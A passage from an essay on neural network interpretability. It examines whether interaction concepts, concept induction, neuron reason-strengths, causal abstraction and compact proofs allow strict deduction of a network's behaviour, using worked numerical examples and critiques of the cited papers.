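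Even the good matches were not exact. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, whereas one would expect errors not to depend on the value of a fully discrete variable. Single units were a less reliable guide to behaviour. In one recurrent network with 20 units, two followed the count closely enough that they might have been labelled "count", but when Grant and colleagues swapped the values of both, the network behaved as predicted only 40% of the time.

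Small transformers solved the same task without keeping a running count. At each step they went back over the earlier tokens, in effect adding 1 for each token read and subtracting 1 for each token written. (Those with built-in position information could partly rely on that instead.) "It keeps a running count" is therefore a good explanation of some of the recurrent networks but is false for these transformers, although both give the right answers. Someone who applied it to a transformer would wrongly expect to change how many tokens it writes by changing the count in its latest vector, which contains no such count.

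## Explaining a network in logical form without assuming that it uses symbols

An explanation in logical form can be true of a network that doesn't use symbols. It might only list the combinations of input parts that raise the output, the kinds of picture that activate a neuron, or the propositions for which a neuron's activity is evidence. It needn't make a claim about the network's internal process, such as "It keeps a running count", which can be false even of a network that counts correctly. Explanations without such claims are a good test of how much anyone can deduce from logical form alone.

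### Interaction concepts

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explains a network's output by the combinations of input parts that contribute to it. The parts can be words, regions of a picture or columns of a table. To mask a part, a researcher replaces it with a neutral baseline, such as an average value. Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in the set T remain unmasked. It is a single number, usually the log odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)). The interaction of a set S is then

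I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where |S| is the number of parts in S. Suppose a network outputs 0 when two parts a and b are both masked, 1 when only a is visible, 1 when only b is visible, and 5 when both are. Each part has an interaction of 1 − 0 = 1 by itself, and the pair has an interaction of 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The 3 is what the two parts contribute together beyond what they contribute separately.

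*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the example "he is a green hand", where the parts of the input are words. "Green" and "hand" together can push a network towards the meaning "beginner", and masking either word removes that effect, so the interaction works like a logical AND. Game theorists call the value of such an interaction the Harsanyi dividend and use it to measure the part of a group's winnings that none of its subgroups accounts for. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) applied it to neural networks.

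The group calls interactions with large effects symbolic concepts. Unlike the concepts in earlier sections, these are sets of input parts, and calculating them doesn't require finding anything inside the network. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) therefore attributes them to the network as a whole rather than to particular neurons.

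### Why exact recovery proves nothing

The interactions of S and all its subsets add up to v(S), as in the example, where 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. This is true of any function, so it is not evidence that the network works by detecting those combinations. If the four outputs were 7, −2, 0.3 and 11, the interactions would be 7, −9, −6.7 and 19.7, which add up to 11.

The interactions I(T) for all sets T within S add up to v(S) because every other output cancels. Each output v(L) appears in the sum once for every set T that contains L and lies within S. It is added if T has an even number of parts beyond those in L, and subtracted if the number is odd. Unless L is S itself, v(L) is added as often as it is subtracted. Ten parts give 1,024 masked outputs and 1,024 interactions, and each list can be calculated from the other. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes the interactions as a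 Möbius transform of the outputs, and adding them up as the inverse transform.

The 2021 paper proves that the Harsanyi dividend is the only faithful measure of these effects, but this holds only if every term must be an AND. *SPEX* (2025) and its successor *ProxySPEX* (2025) instead use a Fourier transform, in which a term changes sign each time one of its parts becomes visible. The outputs 0, 1, 1 and 5 then come from a constant of 1.75, a coefficient of −1.25 for each part and a coefficient of 0.75 for the pair. With both parts visible, each single-part term changes sign once and the pair's term changes sign twice, giving 1.75 + 1.25 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 5. Both descriptions give the same outputs, so no experiment with masked inputs could show whether the pair's "real" coefficient is 3 or 0.75.

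It also could not show how the network arrives at those outputs, because a network that binds fillers to roles and a look-up table with the same masked outputs would have identical interactions. The group uses "faithful" to mean that an explanation matches the network's outputs, which is a weaker claim than that it matches what the network computes. Zhang and colleagues concede that the explanation is a projection of whatever the network does and is "not fully equivalent to the true function".

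### What the tests found

Li and Zhang recognised that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" and tested for properties that exact recovery does not guarantee. They used small networks trained on tables, pictures and three-dimensional shapes.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Count the interactions at least 5% as strong as the strongest one | About 20–80 per input |
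| Transfer between inputs | List the interactions that are most often strong in a category, and see how many of each input's strong ones are on the list | A list of 30–100 usually covers more than 60–80% |
| Transfer between networks | See how many of one network's strong interactions are also strong in another network trained for the same task | 50–95%, compared with under 5% for random sets |
| Discrimination | See how consistently an interaction pushes inputs of one category in the same direction | Usually above 0.8, where 0.5 is the lowest possible score |

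Some networks failed these tests. When Li and Zhang gave training examples wrong labels or added noise to the inputs, transfer and discrimination fell. When they coloured every bird blue and every background red, the networks made little use of combinations of regions, because colour was enough. Exact recovery still held in all these cases, so the tests measure something that exact recovery does not.

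Later experiments found sparsity in much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues chose ten words or phrases from each prompt for language models of up to 14 billion parameters, and ten patches from each picture for image networks. Only about 10 to 79 interactions per input had noticeable effects, depending on the network. The 100 strongest were enough to match the outputs for all 1,024 masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

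Some of this sparsity comes from the method of extraction. A network that recognises sky from any one of ten blue patches is using an OR, which would take 1,023 AND terms to express. The group therefore allows OR terms too, which, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows, are AND terms with masked and unmasked swapped. This gives about twice as many terms as outputs, so many different sets of interactions fit equally well. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a program chooses among them by splitting each output into an AND share and an OR share so that the interactions are as sparse as possible, and by removing small amounts of noise. According to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), interactions extracted with this kind of optimisation are sparser than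 the original ones and generalise better between networks. However, no such search could make 100 terms fit 1,024 arbitrary numbers this closely, so the sparsity also depends on the networks' outputs.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that sparsity follows from three conditions, as long as positive and negative interactions do not almost cancel out:

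- No interaction involves more than some maximum number of parts.
- The average output rises, or at least doesn't fall, as more parts become visible.
- The average output does not drop too steeply as more parts are masked.

For three language models, between 84.5% and 89.9% of inputs met the second condition. The proof's upper bound on the number of strong interactions averaged 184 to 293 per input, depending on the model, while the actual averages were 29 to 51. The newer proof by Zhang and colleagues replaces these conditions with the requirements that the average output rise steadily and smoothly. Its bound still depends on how much positive and negative interactions cancel, which they measured rather than proved.

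Both proofs are about how outputs respond to masking, whatever the network's architecture or internal representations, so they can't show that a network has symbols. Sparsity is also a poor guide to whether it does. The film-review classifier that adds up scores for "superb", "funny" and "dull" has just three interactions, one per word, although it ignores word order. A program that outputs 1 if an odd number of its ten inputs are visible and 0 otherwise follows a clearly symbolic rule, yet all 1,023 of its possible interactions are non-zero, and the largest has a magnitude of 512. The same program needs only two terms in the Fourier version. Ren and colleagues discuss this case and reply that classification tasks don't typically depend on whether a number is odd or even. That is a fair defence of their theorem, but it doesn't justify treating "sparse" and "symbolic" as the same thing.

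### From masked versions to new inputs

Calculating the full list of interactions requires running every masked version of the sentence, so we cannot use the list to predict any of their outputs. Prediction needs a further premise, such as that no interaction in a ten-word sentence involves more than two words. We could then run the network once with every word masked, ten times with one word visible and 45 times with two words visible, and deduce the other 968 outputs from these 56 runs. *ProxySPEX* similarly relies on sparsity to reduce the number of runs.

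This is deduction in the strict sense, and it does not depend on the network having symbols. So Premise 2, that deduction requires symbols, is false if masked versions of a single input count as new cases. The deduction's reliability depends on the premise about interactions, which is rarely exactly true. If the 968 interactions we ignored could each be as large as 0.01, the prediction for the whole sentence could be off by 9.68. We would need a limit on their total, which we cannot get from observing that most of them are small.

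Predicting the output for a different sentence is much harder. Masking can remove "superb" from a review but can't turn it into "dreadful", so we can't use the interactions in the first review to predict the effect of "dreadful". The results on transfer partly address this problem. Zhang and colleagues divided pictures of faces and three-dimensional models of motorbikes into nine parts each, such as the nose and the left eye for faces. A list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong ones for an average face and 68.7% for an average motorbike. But only 81 possible interactions involve one or two of the nine parts, so a list of 100 could do well simply because most strong interactions involve few parts.

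Even with perfect coverage, we would know only which combinations affect the output, not by how much. To deduce the output for a new motorbike, we would need limits on the size of these effects. Suppose that for every motorbike, the light and front wheel together add between 2 and 3 to the log odds, and everything else adds between −1 and 1. The log odds are then at least 1, so the network gives "motorbike" a probability of at least 73%. Published results are averages and distributions over the examples tested, which do not establish limits for every motorbike.

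Simple interactions are the better candidates for such limits. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image network on separate halves of a dataset and compared their interactions. The copies shared more than 70% of the total effect of single parts, but only about 33% of the total effect of combinations of six. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues proved under stated assumptions that networks first learn simple interactions and later add complex ones, and they associate the later stage with overfitting.

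Interactions currently let someone calculate a network's outputs for masked versions of one input. The calculation is exact if the network has already been run on every version, and approximate if the ignored interactions are small. For other inputs of the same category, interactions help someone guess which combinations will matter and whether they will raise or lower the output.

### Concept Induction

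Concept Induction describes a neuron's behaviour with a logical expression built from a hierarchy of concepts. It takes positive examples P, negative examples N and a knowledge base K, and looks for an expression E such that K implies that E applies to every example in P but does not imply that E applies to any example in N. If no expression separates the two sets perfectly, it returns the best approximations.

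In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a network that classifies pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer, 50 of which were ever active. For each neuron, P contained the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and N contained those that activated it to at most 20%. The knowledge base was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They linked these classes to the pictures using existing labels for the objects shown. One neuron's label was "crosswalk", and another's was "footboard AND chain".

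If the hierarchy lists taxis under cars, the program can deduce that a picture of a taxi contains a car. But as with the long freight train, this conclusion is about the picture, while the claim that pictures of cars activate the neuron is a generalisation from examples.

With two million classes to choose from, the program can nearly always find an expression that fits. The labels for all 50 neurons classified at least 96% of the examples correctly. To test the labels on new pictures, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each one. The label "paper towels AND jar" had fitted 99.9% of the original examples, but none of the 87 new pictures activated its neuron. For "crosswalk", 89% of the new pictures activated the neuron, compared with 29% of pictures found with other labels.

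A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the neuron, and 20 labels met this threshold. In a further test on held-out pictures, 19 of those 20 neurons were significantly more active for their own label than for others. When GPT-4 proposed labels from the same kind of examples, 25 neurons passed both stages, although many shared broad labels such as "street scene". Using logic to find a label lets us trace where it came from, but evidently doesn't make it more likely to be right.

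Dalal and colleagues also give each label an error margin, which is the share of pictures without the concept that activate the neuron. For the "buffet" neuron, 12.4% of Google pictures without a buffet raised its activation above 20% of its maximum. They conclude that when the neuron passes this threshold, one can infer that the picture shows a buffet and be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

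That does not follow, because the chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet, the neuron falsely detects one in 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 pictures. Even if it also detects all ten real buffets, 123 of its 133 detections, or about 92%, are wrong. If half of the pictures show buffets, the neuron makes about 62 false detections and at most 500 correct ones, so as few as 11% of its detections could be wrong.

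The margins also change from one collection of pictures to another. Dalal and colleagues compared the Google pictures with 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, the dataset they had used to train the network, after paying people to complete its labels. Many margins were lower for ADE20K, but the buffet neuron's rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. At a threshold of 40%, the margin for "crosswalk" rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, though they list "crosswalk" among the confirmed results. Groups of neurons can be more precise: when all four neurons associated with skyscrapers had to pass the 20% threshold, the margin was 0.9% for the Google pictures and 0.5% for ADE20K.

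More recently, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, tested properties of the picture itself instead of the objects in it. They described patches of agricultural pictures by measures such as texture and edges, and used four kinds of image network. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual feature, 27.4% passed the tests on held-out pictures. The average pass rate was 40.2% in middle layers but only 12.0% in deep ones, so how well the method works depends heavily on the layer.

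If a neuron is labelled "vehicle" and the hierarchy lists ambulances as vehicles, one can deduce that ambulances activate the neuron only if the label holds for every vehicle. The tests establish only the rate at which vehicles activate it. If a tenth of the vehicles tested were ambulances, the neuron could respond to 80% of the vehicles and to no ambulances. For pictures like those tested, a confirmed label therefore supports an estimate of how often the concept will activate the neuron. It supports no conclusion about which scene the network will report, because the tests did not measure the neuron's effect on the output.

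### Neurons as reasons for propositions

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat a neuron's activity as a reason for or against propositions such as "this picture shows a 3". They take a sample of inputs, often with their labels, and call each one a possible world. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "this picture shows a 3" is the set of sampled pictures of a 3. The neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations across the sample.

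To find how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, one starts with a probability for each world, multiplies it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which this changes the odds of the proposition:

strength = ½ log(new odds / old odds).

Suppose two of four equally probable pictures show a 3. If a neuron's activation is 1 for the 3s and 0 for the others, the odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e, or about 2.72, and the neuron's strength as a reason is ½. A negative strength would make the neuron a reason against the picture showing a 3. One neuron can be a reason for several propositions, which suits neurons that respond to unrelated things. The vector for a group of neurons is the sum of their vectors.

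As with interactions, the numbers exist whether or not they reveal anything about how the network works. Every neuron has some strength for every proposition that is true in some of the sampled worlds and false in others, including arbitrary collections of pictures. A few extreme activations can also dominate the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for one of 100 pictures of a 3, 0 for the other 99, and 1 for all pictures of other digits. Its strength for "this picture shows a 3" is about 2.2, although it is less active for 99% of the 3s than for any other digit. (Hornischer and Leitgeb give 2.36 as an example of a neuron's strength for this proposition.)

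They found evidence that the strengths matter by intervening on a small image network, which they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. They calculated the strengths from 1,024 pictures. In one test, they changed the network's response to pictures of a digit by altering the 20 hidden neurons that were the strongest reasons against that digit. They replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m was that neuron's average activation. For example, if the average were 0.5, an activation of −1 would become 3.5. For every digit except 1, the network gave a different answer every time.

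Almost any large enough disturbance might stop a network from giving the right answer, so their harder test is more informative. They took pictures of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that were the strongest reasons for a chosen digit, this time to m − 5a. The network then gave the chosen digit about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. Guessing among the nine other digits would be right about 11% of the time, so the strengths contain information about the neurons' effects. But they aren't reliable enough for anyone to deduce what a particular intervention will do.

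Hornischer and Leitgeb also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on film reviews. They calculated strengths for positive and negative sentiment from 1,024 sentences and tested the interventions on 500 others. In the last layer, they changed the numbers in the model's running vector that were the five strongest reasons for the current answer and the five strongest against it. This turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" 97.9% of the time, and correct "negative" answers into "positive" 98.6% of the time. These are successful predictions beyond the original sample, but they are less specific than they may seem because there were only two possible answers and the size of the change differed between the two directions.

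Training can strengthen the connection between reasons and behaviour. When Hornischer and Leitgeb trained the digit network to make its output neurons better reasons for the right digits, success in the harder test rose well above 90% for every digit except 2. This training did not make the network better at resisting pictures altered to fool it. Another way of training for reasons raised success less, to between 60% and 80%, but improved resistance. Hornischer and Leitgeb call the relationship "nontrivial" and leave open what guarantees of faithfulness could be proved.

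Without such guarantees, strict deduction applies only to the sampled inputs. "This picture shows a 3" stands for a set of sampled pictures. That set does not include a new picture, so nothing follows about it unless the neuron responds to new 3s as it did to the old ones. For film reviews in the same format, the evidence supports expecting nearly all of these interventions to reverse the model's answer, but it is not enough to predict which answer the model will give to a new review without an intervention.

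## What it takes to deduce behaviour from an explanation

Confirmed neuron labels and successful interventions let people make good guesses about new inputs, but a guess isn't a deduction. Philosophers have a standard account of what a deductive explanation needs, the deductive-nomological model, which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out for science in general. ("Nomological" means that it involves laws.)

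### Laws, conditions and conclusions

On this model, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion, E, describes the event to be explained. The premises are general laws L₁, L₂, … and statements C₁, C₂, … about the conditions at the time. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube expands first, which gives the mercury more room and lowers its level, and that the level rises once the heat reaches the mercury.

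Hempel and Oppenheim require four things of such an argument:

1. The conclusion follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include at least one general law, and the deduction would fail without it.
3. Experiment or observation could, at least in principle, test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

A prediction has the same form as an explanation and differs only in when people have the premises. We explain the drop in the mercury if we find the laws and conditions after we know it happened, and we can predict the drop if we have them beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. Their view supports Premise 1, though later philosophers have disputed whether understanding needs deduction.

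Their example of an incomplete explanation is that a car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from this alone, because it includes no law and too few of the conditions. "The output was 'zebra' because the stripes direction was active" is incomplete in the same way. In the two-class network used earlier to test labels, we can complete it by adding the law that the network outputs "zebra" whenever the strength of stripes is above ½, and the condition that the strength is 0.7.

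Most findings about concepts in networks give a rate instead of a law. Hempel later treated explanations that rely on rates separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes. If penicillin usually cures an infection and Jones has taken penicillin, it follows only that Jones will probably recover. Likewise, if 89% of new pictures of crosswalks activate the "crosswalk" neuron, it doesn't follow that the next one will.

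Even a generalisation without exceptions may not be a law. In one of Hempel's examples, all the members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 happen to be bald. This doesn't explain why any member is bald, and it gives no reason to think that someone else would have been bald if they had joined. A rule that fits every recorded output of a network could be just as accidental. Hempel never found a satisfactory general definition of the difference between laws and accidental generalisations. But people who study networks have an advantage over people who study gases, because they have the complete formula for the system and can sometimes use it to prove that a generalisation holds for every input.

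### Why running the weights is not enough

The complete formula is a law that meets all four requirements. It gives the output for every possible input, anyone with a computer can test it, and it is true. We can deduce the network's exact output from the weights and a picture by running the network, but this deduction explains very little. Researchers have complete knowledge of the implementation and still don't understand the system, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the paradox of interpretability.

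Philosophers have found simpler cases in which a good deduction is a poor explanation. Suppose a witch hexes some table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt will dissolve, but the hex has nothing to do with it. Wesley Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". A full run of a large network also lets us deduce its answer, but it includes many calculations that make no difference to that answer and doesn't distinguish them from the ones that do.

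Whether a deduction explains its conclusion also depends on its direction. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the angle of the sun, and these explain the length. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, we can deduce from the zebra network's output "zebra" that the strength of stripes was above ½, but the output doesn't explain the strength. Interventions can show this, since lowering the strength below ½ changes the output, while relabelling the output doesn't change the strength.

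An explanation must have few premises to improve on running the network itself. A table of a million recorded outputs has a million premises, each covering only one case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, meaning a description that is shorter than the data and lets one reproduce the data or predict more of it. They add that a zip file is also shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. So a person must also be able to reason with the premises.

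An explanation also needs a stated domain of validity, because without one its law is usually false, as the rule about differing inputs was for the two-unit network. The domain has to cover interventions as well as inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with refusals. If changing one layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, the evidence supports a claim about the effect of that change under the conditions tested, but not the claim that this layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt designed to get round refusals.

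Finally, some of the conclusions must be about cases that nobody has run. Any restatement of the data implies the data, as the exact recovery of outputs from interactions showed. A false law can fit every case used to derive it, so only new cases can show that it is false.

### Why a list of concepts entails nothing

"Stripes, horse-shape, grass" is a list of concepts. It asserts nothing, so nothing follows from it. We could turn it into propositions stating that the directions for stripes, horse-shape and grass are active. But these propositions give only conditions, with no law relating them to the output, so they are compatible both with a network that outputs "zebra" when the stripes direction is active and with one that outputs "zebra" when it is not.

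In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) similarly notes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a language model, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which identifies propositions and the system's attitudes to them. The attitudes matter because a system that includes a war in its model of the world is very different from one that has the war as a goal.

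In Chalmers's view, the long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of the system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log is much more informative than a list of active concepts. But even a perfect log would contain mostly conditions, and to deduce the move we would also need a law, such as that the program makes whatever legal move it has the goal of making.

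Chalmers mentions a principle that could supply the law: a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. But someone who uses this principle to infer the program's goals from its moves learns nothing by deducing the same moves from those goals. To predict something new, she would have to identify the goals another way, for example from activations, or show that goals inferred from past moves also govern later ones.

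Current methods identify propositions only within narrow limits. Edits that change where a model places the Eiffel Tower, like the one Meng and colleagues made, seem to work in only one direction. After an edit that puts the tower in Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". A law about the edited fact would have to be restricted to questions that name the tower and ask for the city. Feng and colleagues went further with probes that use the structure of propositions. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country, so together they can yield "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers calls this suggestive but still far from open-ended.

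An explanation in terms of propositions doesn't require the system's own states to resemble sentences. Chalmers's broad notion of an attitude also covers maps, and even a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Given the law that the thermostat heats whenever the reading is below the goal, we can deduce that it will heat, even though it has no parts that could be reused in a different arrangement.

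### What concept methods put in place of laws

In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023) used the deductive-nomological model to review nine papers from 2018 to 2021 that match human concepts to what networks have learned. Six of the nine mention concept activation vectors. Holmberg and colleagues concluded that the deductive part of the explanation is missing. There is no theory from which a law could follow, so they treat the trained network itself as the law.

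If the network itself is the law, deducing its output means running it, which explains little. In one of the papers, Holmberg and colleagues describe a network that classifies a picture as a bedroom and not a stable because the picture shows a person and a bed. They say only that other pictures with a bed and a person are *likely* to get the same label, which is all one can infer without a further law.

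Two of the nine papers offer something like a law. One builds a decision tree out of concepts, and the other produces logical rules about how eyes, mouth and nose must be placed for the network to recognise a face. Anyone can apply the tree or the rules without running the network, as with the formulas that Ciravegna and colleagues fitted, but the conclusions are only as reliable as the tree or rules are faithful to the network.

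Holmberg and colleagues also found that the papers often rely on causal relations without discussing where these come from, and leave it unclear whether they are explaining the network or the world. These explanations can differ. If every stop sign in the training pictures is on a pole, a network may need to detect a pole before it reports a stop sign. "A stop sign must have a pole" could then be a true law about that network, even though it is false of real roads, and this law would be more useful for predicting the network's mistakes than one about roads.

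### When a simpler model can stand in for the network

Causal abstraction is a test of whether people can use a simple model in place of a network when they make deductions. The simple model has a few variables, each named after a concept, and there is a translation from the network's states to the values of those variables. We can then get from an intervention to a result by two routes:

- Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result.
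- Translate the network's state, make the corresponding intervention in the simple model, and calculate the result there.

If both routes give the same answer for every input and intervention in a stated set, we can use the simple model to deduce what the network will do anywhere in that set.

The two-unit network is small enough to check. Its units are h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. The simple model is the earlier law for non-negative inputs with total T, in which the output is T if T is at most 1 and 2 − T if T is more than 1. We read T from h₁. Inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 give the activation vector (0.7, 0) and an output of 0.7. If we replace that vector with (1.5, 0.5), the one from a run with inputs of 1 and 0.5, the network outputs 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Changing T from 0.7 to 1.5 in the simple model also gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

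The routes agree for every such replacement, because a run with total t always has the vector (t, max(0, t − 1)), and the network's output from that vector follows the simple model's rule. But if we change h₁ to 1.5 and leave h₂ at 0, the network outputs 1.5, while the simple model still gives 0.5. No inputs produce the vector (1.5, 0). The domain of validity therefore includes replacing the whole vector but excludes changing h₁ alone. Steering raises the same problem in larger networks, because adding a multiple of a concept direction can create vectors that no input would produce.

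For a trained network of any size, researchers normally check whether the two routes agree on a sample of cases, as Grant and colleagues did when they swapped counts between runs. Agreement on the sample is evidence for the simple model, but deductions about other cases need the premise that the routes agree there too.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) states a related requirement using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. A researcher can explain a component of a network from its place in the network's structure or from what it computes, and the two explanations must agree. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component computes, so "it is a mathematical function", which is true of every component, is not enough.

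This framework also makes the demand for few premises more precise. Gauderis and colleagues measure an explanation's complexity by the length of its description, and its faithfulness by how much information is needed to correct it. They look for the shortest explanation that is faithful enough for the user's purposes. Faithfulness on ordinary inputs is enough for a user who cares only about those, but predicting the effects of interventions requires measuring faithfulness under interventions.

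### When every step is only nearly right

Real explanations are approximate, and Gauderis and colleagues allow each component's reconstruction to be off by some tolerance ε. The errors can grow from step to step, as they did in the earlier example of repeated doubling. Suppose each of n successive steps adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error it receives by at most K. The final error is then at most

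ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With ten steps and ε = 0.01, the bound on the final error is less than 0.02 if K is ½, 0.1 if K is 1, and more than 10 if K is 2. To bound the final error, we therefore need to know both how closely each step fits and whether later steps amplify or shrink the errors they receive.

A different calculation applies when each step is either right or wrong. Suppose an explanation has ten steps and each holds for 98% of inputs. If the failures are independent, all ten hold for 0.98¹⁰ of inputs, or about 82%. Independence is a strong assumption, because one odd feature of a picture could make several steps fail at once. Without it, all ten steps still hold for at least 80% of inputs, since ten steps that each fail on 2% can't fail on more than 20% in total. The figure is exactly 80% if no two steps fail on the same input, and 98% if all ten fail on the same inputs.

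The 80% figure can be deduced, but only for a collection of inputs on which all ten rates hold. It doesn't determine what the network will do with any one picture. For example, if a fifth of the pictures show night scenes, the explanation could fail for all the night scenes.

The more steps an explanation has, the more reliable each step must be. If a hundred steps each hold for 98% of inputs, they all hold together for about 13% of inputs if their failures are independent, and possibly for none if they aren't. To guarantee that all hundred hold together for at least 80% of inputs, each would have to hold for 99.8%. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments on GPT-OSS, edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. Five successive edits that each worked at that rate would be guaranteed to succeed together in only 51.5% of cases.

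### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs rather than a sample. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

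The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. For the input 40, 35, 35, 35, this gives the 40 about 483 times the weight of each 35, or 99.4% of the total, so the model should output 40. For 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 receives only about 53%, and small effects that the explanation ignores, such as the order of the numbers, could change the answer. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on order, average accuracy stayed essentially the same, at 99.93%.

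They wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each of which sets a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the value that would lower accuracy the most. The table shows three of these kinds of proof, with results averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
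| Brute force | Nothing, because it runs the model on every input | At least 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths, and the small effect of order | At least 95.31% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of a number | At least 70.2% | About 2 million |

The brute-force proof is again a deduction from the weights, which is perfectly accurate but doesn't help anyone understand how the model works. In the more interesting cubic proof, Gross and colleagues showed that a model of this kind gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, each containing at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 30, 7, 25, these include 12, 30, 12, 25 and 7, 30, 7, 25. Once someone has checked that the model gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, we can strictly deduce that it will answer 30, even if nobody has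 ever run it on 12, 30, 7, 25.

Shorter proofs lose accuracy mainly because they have to assume the worst about anything they don't calculate. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, each either 0 or 10, and exactly one of them is 10 on any input. The sum is always 10, but a proof that bounds each term separately must allow for both being 0. Gross and colleagues avoided some such losses by separating the part of a term that varies a lot from the part that hardly varies. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof in the table guarantees only 34.9%.

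Proofs of the same length also tended to give higher minimums when the explanation was more faithful to the model. The explanation assumes that attention depends only on the size of the number, and this was closer to true in some models than in others.

The main obstacle is that unexplained errors build up. Replacing the whole attention calculation with the simple rule about size causes only a small error. But the calculation is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Ruling out that combination requires knowing how the errors interact, and the only way they found to learn this was to multiply out the matrices, which is the work the simplification was meant to avoid.

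Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, even an explanation that predicts a large network's behaviour well may have no short proof. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. That may be the practical choice, but such guarantees would not support strict deduction.

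Their models are also far simpler than a language model, lacking the layers that transformers normally have between attention layers. The proofs produced no important new insight into how the models work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the sequel to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, nevertheless presents the method as a general test for causal explanations of networks, and lists later work on it by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. In this test, a program uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A high minimum is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short calculation is evidence that the explanation is simple.

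The results also count against Premise 2. The largest of four numbers doesn't depend on their order, and these models barely represent order when they decide where to attend. So although the models read and output discrete numbers, they don't rely on an arrangement of parts, which symbols in the full sense would require. The proof with the fewest calculations relies on a continuous law about attention and size.

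### Laws about continuous quantities

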